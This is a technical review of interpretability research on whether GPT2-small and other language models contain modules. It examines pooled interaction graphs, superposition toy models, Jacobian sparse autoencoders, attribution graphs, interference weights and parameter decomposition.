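Every score discussed so far is computed from a single graph that summarises the whole dataset. LIB builds this graph by taking the root mean square of the attributions over all inputs, which can make a network look dense even if it uses only a few edges on any one input.

Suppose two layers have four nodes each, and there are four equally common kinds of input. On the first kind, each node affects only its counterpart in the next layer, with strength 1. On the second, third and fourth kinds, it affects only the node one, two or three places further along, also with strength 1, wrapping around at the end of the row. For any single input, the graph has four separate edges and a Q of 0.75. Over the whole dataset, each of the 16 possible edges has strength 1 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its root mean square is 0.5. The pooled graph is therefore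 uniform, and its Q is zero. Other kinds of average wouldn't help, because they would also give all 16 edges the same weight.

The root mean square and the logarithm together give rare edges relatively large weights. With ε = 0.01, an edge with strength 1 on only 1% of inputs has half the logarithmic weight of an edge with strength 1 on every input. If a thousand specialised computations each used different edges on a small share of the text, all of their edges would appear in the graph with substantial weights.

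Unlike a flaw in Q, this could explain part of the ablation result, because the test deletes the same edges on every input. In the example with four kinds of input, deleting any edge damages the computation on a quarter of the data, so the test would have to keep all 16. Similarly, GPT2-small may need 5% to 20% of its edges over a large collection of text but far fewer for any one token.

Graphs for single inputs, drawn from the attributions before averaging, would show whether averaging hides modules. Such a study could cover only a small sample of tokens, because it would need the slower exact method and would produce about 14 million numbers per token across GPT2-small's attention and MLP layers. The exact method is needed because the random signs that speed up the calculation mix the tokens of a sequence together.

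If the same groups appeared on nearly every token, the pooled graph should have shown them too, so the scoring would be the likely reason it didn't. If each token's graph were sparse but the groups changed from one token to the next, the model would have no fixed modules among its directions, though a researcher could still sort the tokens by their graphs and look for modules within each kind. If even the single-token graphs were dense, averaging would not be the cause of the low modularity.

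Another approach ignores interactions and measures which parts of a network are active on the same inputs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, hosts a comparison of ten ways to measure how closely two parts of a network are related. It tested them on 20 published model checkpoints in which the correct groups were known, and scored each by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. Measuring how strongly parts were active together scored 0.99, while measures based on the gradients of the output scored close to zero. LIB's edges also come from derivatives, but between neighbouring layers, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It does show that the definition of an edge can determine whether a search finds groups known to exist.

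The threshold also mattered in that comparison. Two of the methods first used it to reduce each part's activity to on or off. The score was 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.76 with 0.01.

Derivatives can also miss an effect entirely. Attention uses softmax, which turns a set of scores into weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the others, the softmax is saturated, and small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights. In the comments on Apollo Research's summary, a reader wondered whether this had caused LIB to fail. The person who replied doubted it, because evaluating the gradients along the whole path from the baseline had given qualitatively similar results. Missing edges would also make the graph too sparse, which is the opposite of what Bushnaq and colleagues found.

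A modified ablation test would directly measure the effect of averaging. A researcher would rank the edges separately for each token and keep only the strongest ones for that token, instead of deleting the same edges everywhere. Choosing edges for each token gives the test more freedom, which would account for part of any improvement. Running the same test in the PCA basis and in a randomly rotated one would show how large that part is. If GPT2-small needed a few hundred edges per layer in the LIB basis instead of tens of thousands, and the other two bases needed many more, most of the density would come from combining different computations into one graph.

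## Why would sparse features in superposition look densely connected among directions?

Pooling many inputs into one graph is most misleading when each input uses a different small part of the network. Sparse features in superposition would cause this, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that LIB failed on language models because it did not account for superposition.

Apollo Research had left superposition out for simplicity and to make an independent bet, though it acknowledged that sparse autoencoders had already produced interpretable features. By the time it published, further progress with sparse autoencoders had made superposition look more promising to it. None of this is evidence about GPT2-small's graph. The explanation depends on whether superposition can make a network of separate parts look densely connected, which a calculation can check.

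### Three features in a plane

Suppose two successive layers each store three features along the three arrows from earlier, 120 degrees apart in a plane. Exactly one feature is active on each input, and each feature drives only its counterpart in the next layer. The graph of the features then has three separate edges.

On each input, the Jacobian responds only to movement along the active feature's direction. Averaging JᵀJ over the three equally common cases gives exactly ½ times the identity matrix, so LIB can't single out any pair of axes. For any perpendicular axes in the two layers, the mean squared derivative on each of the four edges is between 0.125 and 0.375, so no choice of axes removes an edge.

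### Twenty thousand features in 768 dimensions

The same thing happens at the width of GPT2-small. The following model is an invented illustration. A layer with d = 768 stores N = 20,000 features along random directions φₙ of length 1, and the next layer stores 20,000 features along random directions ψₙ. Feature n drives feature n in the next layer with strength 1 and affects no other. On each input a random set of k = 50 features is active, and the layer transmits only those. The Jacobian is then

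J(x) = Σ ψₙφₙᵀ,

where the sum runs over the active features. Each term is an outer product, a matrix that reads the activation along φₙ and writes the result along ψₙ. A random direction has a nonzero coordinate on every axis, so each term, and also their sum, has 768 × 768 = 589,824 nonzero entries.

When LIB averages JᵀJ over inputs, the terms that combine two different features nearly cancel, because their directions in the next layer are almost perpendicular. This leaves

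M ≈ (k/N) Σ φₙφₙᵀ ≈ (k/d) I,

where the sum now runs over all 20,000 features and I is the identity matrix. The directions φₙ point almost evenly in all directions, so M is about 0.065 times the identity. Random directions crowd together slightly in some places, which spreads the eigenvalues between about 0.65 and 1.43 times their average. LIB would therefore still return definite axes, but these would follow the accidental crowding and not any single feature.

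The covariance of the activations is proportional to the same sum of φₙφₙᵀ, so the Jacobian adds almost no information beyond the activations. In this model LIB should do little better than PCA, which is roughly what Bushnaq and colleagues found in GPT2-small.

If the axes are unrelated to the features, the mean squared derivative is k/d², about 0.000085, on every edge, and varies by only about 2% from edge to edge. The same network looks completely different in the two descriptions:

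| | Among features | Among directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per layer | 20,000 | 768 |
| Interactions on one input | 50 | 589,824 |
| Interactions over all inputs | 20,000 of 400 million possible | all 589,824 possible |
| Q with a null model for two layers | almost 1 | about 0 |

Better axes could reveal only a small part of the structure. If one axis points along φₙ and another in the next layer points along ψₙ, the mean squared derivative between them rises to about k/N = 0.0025, 30 times that of an ordinary edge. But 768 axes can align with at most 768 of the 20,000 pairs, or about 4%. The other pairs would still be spread over all the edges.

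For a single input, the singular vectors of J give a graph with only 50 edges. But two inputs share on average 50 × 50/20,000 = 0.125 active features, so a basis that suits one input is usually useless for another.

### Where the illustration is too kind

The model assumes that the layer can transmit the active features and block the others, which a matrix alone cannot do. If the layer were linear, its Jacobian would be the sum of all 20,000 outer products on every input. LIB would split it into 768 separate edges, as it does for any linear network, but these edges need not match any features. Interference between features would also add noise of typical size √(kN)/d = 1.3 to an active feature's output of 1.

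The nonlinear units therefore have to detect which features are active, which is difficult when the features overlap. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a unit that reads one feature also picks up interference of order √(k/d), which is 0.26 here. If a reading above ½ counts as active, about 500 inactive features would pass, ten times the number of active ones. With k = 5, the interference falls to 0.08 and practically no inactive features pass. But the graph among directions would look just as dense, since even five outer products fill all 589,824 entries.

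The number of features a layer can hold depends on the decoder that reads them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination. Sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of features that accounts for the activations, can do this with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. An MLP layer cannot run such a search, so a network could store features that its next layer cannot read reliably.

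GPT2-small's edges are also unlikely to be as uniform as the model's. Some have large weights because GPT2-small's position directions are active on all text and its residual stream copies information forward. If all edges had equal weight, deleting 80% of them would shrink each output feature to about a fifth of its strength, which would probably raise the loss by more than 0.1.

### Computing with overlapping features

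Storing features along overlapping directions is easier than computing with them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the computation directly. Hänni and Mendel had also worked on LIB. Their main example is a layer that receives m features, each either 0 or 1, and computes the AND of every pair. A single ReLU unit can compute one AND as

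relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. With one unit for every pair, 20,000 features would need about 200 million units.

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, different pairs of features share the same units. Each unit sums a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the outputs of all the units whose subsets include both features 1 and 2 shows whether both are active. If they are, all of these units fire. If only one is active, a unit fires only if its subset contains another active feature, which is rare when features are sparse. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only like √m up to logarithmic factors, where m is the total number of features, even if the input features are in superposition.

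The theorem holds for very large m and doesn't apply directly to a network like GPT2-small. In the basic version of the construction, a unit reads each feature with probability log²m/√d. For m = 20,000 and d = 768, this exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability. Li and colleagues instead derive explicit thresholds for a single layer that reads every AND from randomly placed features. With 50 of 20,000 features active, their formulas give thresholds of about 8,000 to 11,000 dimensions, depending on the bias and how strictly errors are counted. The formulas are only approximate at this size, but even half the lowest threshold would be far more than 768.

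Deeper networks face an additional problem because errors from one layer enter the next. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that clean up the errors, which lets a network of width d emulate a circuit of width about d^1.5, again up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of active features. They see weak evidence for such a cleaning mechanism in earlier experiments on GPT2-small, in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output.

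Adler and Shavit obtained a higher capacity in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), their capacity is nearly quadratic in the width because they apply a threshold after each stage. They also proved lower bounds on the number of parameters such a network needs.

These results show that separate computations can share neurons without merging. They are weaker evidence about whether language models work this way. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that they treat only yes-or-no features, and that it is unclear whether a significant fraction of a real network's features is sparse.

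### Fitting whole circuits into one network

Pairwise ANDs are very simple, but a module may carry out several steps. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea to small networks that perform arbitrary tasks. It argues that if there are T such networks with n parameters each, and only k are in use on any input, one large network with roughly kTn parameters can run them all. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the number of weights rather than neurons.

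This is closer to the question about modules, because the small networks are separate by design even though they share neurons and directions. The large network's parameters are a sum of vectors, one for each circuit, and there cannot be more circuits than parameters. So a network can have more features than dimensions without having more operations than weights. Apollo Research also points out that a circuit may occupy a subspace of several dimensions and span several layers. In that case, even a dictionary of single directions for each layer could split a circuit into pieces that make little sense separately.

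The first version of the mathematics contained an error. *Circuits in Superposition* treats the noise as staying small from layer to layer, but *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) found that it grows too large over several layers. Active circuits leak some signal into inactive ones, and in the next layer this comes back to the active circuits as noise. The revised construction limits the damage by giving each circuit only a few neurons and using the flat part of the ReLU to block noise in inactive circuits. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit is then about

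√(zT) · d/D,

where T is the total number of circuits, z the number active at once, d the width of each circuit and D the width of the large network. The error also grows slowly with depth.

If each feature in the illustration counts as a circuit of width 1, this formula again gives 1.3, which is larger than the signal, so a network of width 768 could not compute with 20,000 features in this way if 50 were active at once. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that the maximum number of circuits is about D²/(z²d²), again up to logarithmic factors. For circuits of width 1 in a layer of width 768, the maximum is about 240 if 50 are active and about 24,000 if five are. By contrast, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Superposition can therefore explain a dense graph of GPT2-small only if few circuits are active on each token or the model handles noise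 better than these constructions do.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) built networks with hand-written weights that perform many separate rotations of two-dimensional inputs, and found that small networks have little room for circuits in superposition. A comment under the post reports that the revised framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. If the same limit held at width 768, about 590 circuits of width 2 would fit, compared with 384 if each had its own neurons.

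### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a layer of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When the loss was instead the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative without superposition.

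Shi and colleagues report that each feature in this network used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they transplanted one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network output the second feature in every pair tested. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. However, changing the loss was enough to change which of the two solutions training produced, and language models train on cross-entropy, so the result does not settle what GPT2-small learned.

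Learned circuits may also be denser than constructed ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, but it found dense circuits in networks trained on the pairwise AND task. Even in a network that computes in superposition, features could therefore be harder to separate than the pairs in the illustration.

### A prediction and its controls

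If superposition hides the modules, they should appear when the graph's nodes are features from an overcomplete dictionary instead of directions. If LIB chose its axes badly, a better set of at most 768 directions per layer should reveal them. If the graph measure was at fault, a better score should reveal them in the existing graph. If the computation is densely interdependent, the dictionary features should be densely connected too.

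The modules are supposed to reflect what the network has learned, so they should also be absent from an untrained network of the same design. However, Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of sparse features readable, although no later layer uses these ANDs. A dictionary trained on an untrained network could thus contain entries that look meaningful. The control should therefore compare the interactions that affect the output, not the number of readable features.

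A more serious objection is that a large enough dictionary may make any network look sparse. If each layer has 20,000 entries and 50 are active on each input, at most 2,500 of the 400 million pairs between two layers can interact on that input, whatever the network does. In the extreme case, a dictionary could memorise the data by having one entry for every input. Each input would activate only its own entry in each layer, and the graph would consist of separate pairs. Q would be close to 1 even if the weights were random, so it would reveal nothing about the network.

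Trained dictionaries are far from this extreme, but common evaluations may not show how far. Shi and colleagues point to sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several tests, even though their directions barely moved from their random starting points. A low edge count or a high Q in a dictionary's graph would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

A fair test would compare a dictionary trained on the trained model with two controls. One control is a dictionary of the same size, with the same number of active entries, trained on an untrained copy of the model. The other is a dictionary of random directions for the trained model. The test would measure how many edges each dictionary's graph needs on held-out text, and how well the graph splits into groups relative to shuffled versions of itself. Repeating it with larger dictionaries would show whether the groups keep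 roughly the same members or break up. If the first dictionary's graph needs as many edges as the control graphs and splits no better, its apparent modules probably come from the dictionary.

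## Do sparse features interact in modules where directions did not?

If superposition kept LIB from finding GPT2-small's modules, they should show up in a graph whose nodes are sparse features. Since 2025, researchers have built such graphs with edges based on derivatives, on the weights connecting two features, or on how often features are active together. How sparse the graph looks depends heavily on which kind of edge is used.

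### Dictionaries trained for sparse interactions

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues) introduced the closest successor to LIB. Like LIB, the method aims to describe two neighbouring layers so that few of the derivatives between them are large. But it allows far more features than dimensions, and it finds them by training instead of computing eigenvectors.

The researchers placed one sparse autoencoder at the input of an MLP block and another at its output. Each keeps only the k most active features on a token and sets the rest to zero. To get from input features to output features, one turns the active input features back into a vector, runs the MLP on it, and encodes the result with the second autoencoder. Let J be the Jacobian of this whole chain, x and y the MLP's true input and output, and x̂ and ŷ the reconstructions. The training loss is

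L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|,

where MSE is the mean squared error and the sum runs over all pairs of an input feature j and an output feature i. With λ = 0, this amounts to training two ordinary autoencoders separately.

Four derivatives of ½ have the same sum of squares as one derivative of 1, but twice the sum of absolute values, so a penalty on absolute values favours the single edge. This penalty would have distinguished the true axes from rotated ones in the earlier example of two separate ReLU units, which LIB could not do because it relies on squared derivatives. Averaged over the inputs, the absolute derivatives in that example add up to 1 along the true axes and 1.5 along the rotated ones.

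Computing J in full would be hopeless. With 32,000 features on each side it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k features are active on each side, so only k² entries matter, which for k = 32 is 1,024. Farnik and colleagues make the other entries exactly zero by applying the top-k selection a second time to the input features. This changes no values but blocks the derivatives of the inactive ones. The remaining k × k block is

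J = E W₂ D W₁ F,

where the columns of F are the directions of the active input features, W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weight matrices, D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the activation function, and the rows of E are the directions along which the second autoencoder reads its active features. On the smallest model, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

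They tested the method on Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using k = 32 and 300 million tokens of text. They measured sparsity by counting how many of the Jacobian's 1,024 active entries exceeded small cut-offs such as 0.01. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries, especially at higher λ. At λ of about 0.5 for the largest model and 1 for the smallest, the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary autoencoders, while the language model's loss with the reconstructed activations was only slightly worse. Above λ = 1 the reconstructions got worse, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. Automatic interpretability scores for the features stayed about the same.

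A penalty on the size of derivatives could shrink them all without making the graph sparser. To check this, the researchers treated the Jacobian as one long list of numbers and compared norms that weight the largest entries differently. If every entry shrank by half, all the norms would halve. But the norms that depend mostly on the largest entries stayed roughly the same while the others fell, so most of the change was a gain in sparsity.

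Although derivatives describe only small changes, they also predicted the effects of larger changes for most pairs of features. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% of the relationships were straight lines and another 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it. When the researchers lowered an input feature by 1, a large change given the median activity of 2.5, the derivative correctly predicted the effect for 97.7% of pairs.

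The most useful result for the question of modules comes from a control in which Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers with randomly re-initialised weights. The Jacobians of the trained models were always substantially sparser, and the penalty improved sparsity more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary autoencoders score about equally well for interpretability on trained and random transformers, so the sparsity of interactions distinguishes trained from random transformers in a way that interpretability scores do not. The Jacobian comparison uses fixed cut-offs, so a difference in the overall scale of the derivatives could account for part of the gap in sparsity.

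This is evidence of sparsity, but it is little evidence about modules. Farnik and colleagues did not divide the graph into groups or report a modularity score. Their method covers one MLP at a time and no attention layers, and the output features of one MLP are not the input features of the next, so the edges don't form a graph of the whole network. One of the strongest edges they examined links an input feature that is active just before the "'t" in words like "didn't" to an output feature active in the same place. If most strong edges were like this one, the graph would split into pairs and have a high Q, but each pair would contain only one concept.

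The pairs are also rarely active. Among feature pairs in the largest model that had a nonzero derivative at least once in 10,000 web documents, the median pair had one on six tokens and the mean was 119. A graph pooled over these documents would therefore have a huge number of edges, most of them based on a handful of observations.

### Graphs for a single prompt

In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that follows features through all the layers of a language model. It uses transcoders, which are wide networks with a sparse middle layer, trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. For a given prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges measure how much each feature contributes to the others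 and to the model's prediction.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT2-small. The researchers trained 49,152 features for each layer, or 589,824 in all, with an average of 79 active at once. The version they used had a token accuracy of 59%, so it is an imperfect copy of the model. They then drew the graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Other researchers had already identified neurons in GPT2-small that suppress years that are too early.

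The graph had many features running from the "11" to the final position, and some were easy to interpret. One feature in layer 8 is most active on the later years in lists of dates and promotes large numbers. It does so whatever the first year is, so it can promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributes only when the first year is between 6 and 14, and promotes answers from 10 to about 30. Goodfire suggested there could be many similar features for other ranges.

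If features respond to particular ranges of years, a prompt about 1711 and one about 1790 would use partly different features for the same task. A module for comparing years would combine many such sets of features, and no single prompt's graph would show all of it. Features for different ranges would never be active together, so the graphs of individual prompts would connect them only through features active for both ranges.

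Attribution graphs are sparse partly by construction, since they leave out every inactive feature. They can still be hard to read, and Deng, Hu and colleagues note that they can contain hundreds of densely connected nodes. Researchers at Anthropic grouped similar features by hand into "supernodes", a step that Goodfire skipped. The groups in such graphs are therefore people's interpretations, not the results of a search that could have found no groups.

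### Weights between features and interference

A graph that holds for every prompt needs edges that don't depend on the prompt. The natural choice is the virtual weight, which is the effect of one feature on another based only on the model's weights. To calculate it, one takes the direction the first feature writes to, passes it through any weights in between, and takes the dot product with the direction the second feature reads from.

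Suppose a network stores three features along the three arrows in the plane and reads them out along the same arrows. Each feature should connect only to itself. Its virtual weight to itself is 1, but its virtual weight to each of the others is −½, because the arrows are not perpendicular. Three of the nine weights are the connections the network was trained to make. The other six are interference weights, which exist only because three features share two dimensions.

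In the larger illustration, with 20,000 features along random directions in 768 dimensions, each feature has one real weight of size 1 and 19,999 interference weights that average about 0.029 in size and add up to about 576. If we calculated Q from the sizes of the virtual weights, the correct division into 20,000 separate pairs would score about 0.002. Rewriting the network in terms of its true features therefore wouldn't reveal its modules unless we also removed the interference.

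A cut-off would separate the real weights from the interference weights in this example, because the real weights are so much larger. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, looked at how often that works. Their first network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and had to recover them. They trained it twice from different random starting points. The weights from a feature to itself were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

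Olah and colleagues' second network is more relevant to modules because it had to imitate a modular computation. That computation had 128 features in eight blocks of 16, with connections only inside the blocks. Only a tenth of those connections were nonzero, leaving about 200 real weights out of 16,384. The small network had to do this computation through 16 dimensions. After training, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them cleanly. Olah and colleagues could not find a setting in which this pattern survived training to convergence, and they asked readers to treat the whole note as an early result with low confidence.

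An appendix to the note describes a network trained on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because an overlap between features does no harm if they are never active at the same time. A graph of virtual weights could therefore have its strongest edges between groups of features that never interact in practice, whereas a search for modules needs those edges to be weak.

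One can define interference weights as the difference between the observed weights and those of an ideal larger network without overlap, or as the weights that don't help the model's predictions. Researchers can test the second definition in a real model by removing weights and measuring the loss. Anthropic had already seen signs of interference weights in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding interference weights was a main reason for drawing a separate graph for each prompt.

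Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million, and gave each weight two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed.

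One example is the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest virtual weight to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has is harmful, but that effect is about a thousandth as large as that of the most effective weights from the same token. When the weights are ranked by effectiveness instead, the top ones all promote plausible capital-letter endings, including the correct "E".

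Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel. The largest positive weights into a feature that marks line breaks came from token position. Position affects this feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions cancel almost exactly. A graph with an edge for each route would show two strong connections with almost no combined effect.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, and Turner and colleagues concluded that the model was still dense in this basis. They doubted that a better ranking would help much, because they estimated that almost half of all the virtual weights are at least slightly helpful. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness might take about 2.4% of the weights,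 but keeping 99% would take about 13.6%. These estimates ignore how weights interact when many are removed at once.

These proportions are similar to those for LIB in GPT2-small, where 5% to 20% of the edges had to be kept to limit the loss increase to 0.1. The models, nodes and rankings are all different, so the match may be a coincidence. The density still counts against the idea that sparse features alone would make a pooled graph sparse. A graph this dense can still split into separate blocks, and Turner and colleagues did not look for groups, so the result isn't evidence against modules. Several of their transcoder's features responded to unrelated things, and they suspect that a better basis would be sparser.

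### Groups of features that are active together

The interference problem disappears if two features get an edge only when they are active on the same text. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They used existing autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer and prompts that asked for facts about countries, translations of English words, or other forms of verbs. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token. They joined two features in neighbouring layers if their activity was correlated above 0.9 across the tokens, and removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each group was a set of features that remained connected.

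This procedure needs no modularity score, but it also has no comparison with chance. If two features are active only on the same single token of a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, so they easily get an edge. Features that fire only on the word "China" would therefore end up in one group, whether or not they influence each other. Eight of the ten country groups started in the first layer, as one would expect if the residual stream simply carried the word's identity forward. An untrained network might well produce similar groups.

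The interventions are better evidence. For most questions, only two or three groups of features had a large effect on the answer. When the researchers deleted the group for China and strengthened the one for Nigeria, a question about China's language got the answer "English". Switching countries worked in 96% of attempts, switching the kind of fact in 93%, and switching both in 90%. Using only the most influential feature of each group gave rates of 83%, 83% and 75%, so the full groups helped, but one feature per group accounted for most of the success. The rates for verbs were much lower, at 48%, 23% and 19%.

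They also tested whether deleting a group damages other abilities. Without any deletion, the model answered every question correctly. The table shows its accuracy after deletion, leaving out the questions whose own groups were deleted:

| Deleted groups | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verb forms | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

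The groups for countries and translations are fairly selective, but deleting the groups for verbs damages all three tasks by similar amounts. Deng and colleagues also chose the groups for each concept by hand, using somewhat different rules for each task, and covered only tasks that the model already did perfectly.

The frequently active features they removed at the start may matter as much as the groups, since deleting them made the model's output incoherent. These features resemble the position directions in LIB's graphs, which connect to almost everything, but Bushnaq and colleagues kept those. Some of the apparent modularity of Gemma's features may therefore come from leaving out the hubs.

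The search with the best random baseline used neurons. Shilov and colleagues built the baseline for their communities in Llama 3.1 8B by swapping neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size, the layers it covered and how often each neuron appeared. The real communities passed the causal tests more than three times as often as the shuffled ones.

They also tried choosing the neurons by how active they were, without using derivatives of the prediction. The resulting communities passed on only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. This is a reason for caution about graphs based only on joint activity. It also seems to conflict with the comparison of ten measures hosted by Goodfire, where joint activity recovered groups known in advance almost perfectly and gradients of the output failed. The tests differ, though, because here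 a group has to control the model's prediction.

Shilov and colleagues used a version of the Leiden algorithm that compares a community's density with a fixed threshold instead of with chance, which avoids the resolution limit. The threshold controls the size of the communities. Communities found at the best threshold explained part of the prediction on 5.7% of prompts, and pooling six thresholds nearly doubled that share. At each threshold, a neuron could belong to only one community, although it may take part in several computations.

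Some communities are clearly specialised. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community for "an" passed the tests, 99.7% ended in that word. Deleting its six neurons strongly changed the predictions after "an", while deleting six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. But the six neurons don't seem to form a chain of steps. One neuron in layer 14 restores most of the effect, yet deleting it alone hardly matters because others make up for it. The researchers compare this to redundant voting.

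Members of a community that contribute to a prediction in parallel need not influence each other, so an interaction graph could show no edges between them. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, deleting one neuron ruined the prediction. Some communities may therefore be modules in the interaction graph and others not.

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) clustered autoencoder features from GPT2-small by the patterns of words that surround their strongest activations. It found families related to punctuation, particular languages and scripts, or code, and the clusters were stable across settings and random seeds. Two features for different kinds of punctuation can belong to the same family without either affecting the other, so these clusters aren't evidence about whether the features interact in modules.

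### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Since 2025, several LIB researchers have pursued a different approach, parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts rather than its activations into features. The aim is to use the final weights to recover terms like the outer products that linked pairs of features in the 20,000-feature illustration.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) describe the latest version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products. There can be more of these parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can deal with superposition. A second network estimates how important each part is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training keeps these values as low as possible while preserving the model's predictions when the unimportant parts are removed, wholly or partly and in any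 combination. The method searches for the most damaging combinations. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so the method has to count both as important.

Braun and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that the method needs fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, and that the parts are about as easy to interpret. Some parts of the attention layers span several attention heads. They also drew attribution graphs between the parts for particular inputs, and used their understanding of the parts to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

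Braun and colleagues use "modular" in a weaker sense. They call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and they assume that networks are modular in this sense. Two parts that are rarely in use can still interact strongly whenever they are. The method includes a step that clusters the small parts into larger components, which would be natural candidates for modules, but the researchers rarely used it because they could usually interpret the small parts without it. Their graphs describe single inputs, so they don't show whether the parts form groups across the whole dataset. A graph pooled across inputs could also be affected by interference again, since Turner and colleagues expect similar unwanted connections between the parts of a parameter decomposition.

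### What the dictionaries contribute

Any network looks sparse when described with a large enough dictionary, so a fair test compares how sparsely a trained model's features interact, or how clearly they group, with what the same method would find by chance.

The answer is a cautious yes for sparsity. Farnik and colleagues ran a control with random weights, which could have shown no difference, and found a substantial one. But the control covers only single MLPs, and the features came from a method that rewards sparse interactions. None of these studies ran the other control, a dictionary of random directions on the trained model.

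The evidence for modules is much thinner. The best evidence is that deleting groups of units has selective effects, on countries and translations in Gemma and on "an" in Llama. In both cases the units in a group are active or influential together, and the groups account for only a few chosen tasks or about a tenth of prompts. None of these studies divided a graph of interactions between sparse features into groups and compared the result with shuffled edges, which is the comparison needed to test the superposition explanation. That explanation is somewhat more plausible now, since features do interact more sparsely after training. But the one pooled graph with measured effects, in a tiny transformer, was still dense. An imperfect dictionary could be the cause, as Turner and colleagues suspect, or the computation could really depend on that many interactions.

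## Is the computation itself densely interdependent?

The explanations so far assume that GPT2-small has modules and that something about the measurement concealed them. But the interactions may have looked dense because the model's computation is densely interdependent. Bushnaq and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect modules. They argue that training favours parameter settings with a lot of degeneracy, and that modular networks tend to have more of it.

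### Why modules seemed likely

The parameter settings that give nearly the same outputs as a trained network, with an average squared difference below a small cut-off ε, form a region. This region is large if many parameters can change without affecting the outputs. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures how quickly the region shrinks as ε falls, and Bushnaq and colleagues derive an effective parameter count from this rate. In the simplest case, a network with 100 parameters, 30 of which have no effect, has an effective count of 70.

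Moving along one free direction can also block another. If a network has three weights and its loss is w₁², the loss is zero whenever w₁ is zero, so the settings with zero loss fill a plane. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁²w₂², the settings with zero loss form a cross. If both weights start at zero, either can move alone without raising the loss, but moving both raises it. The two apparent free directions therefore amount to only one degree of freedom.

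A connection between modules can cause this blocking. Suppose w₁ scales a signal in one module, a link of strength c carries the signal to a second module, and w₂ scales its effect on the second module's output. If the unscaled signal has a mean square of 1 and both weights start at zero, the loss is c²w₁²w₂². Suppose also that both weights range from −1 to 1 and the loss cut-off ε is 0.0001. The share of settings that stay below the cut-off is 5.6% with c = 1, 33% with c = 0.1, and 100% with c = 0.01 or no link.

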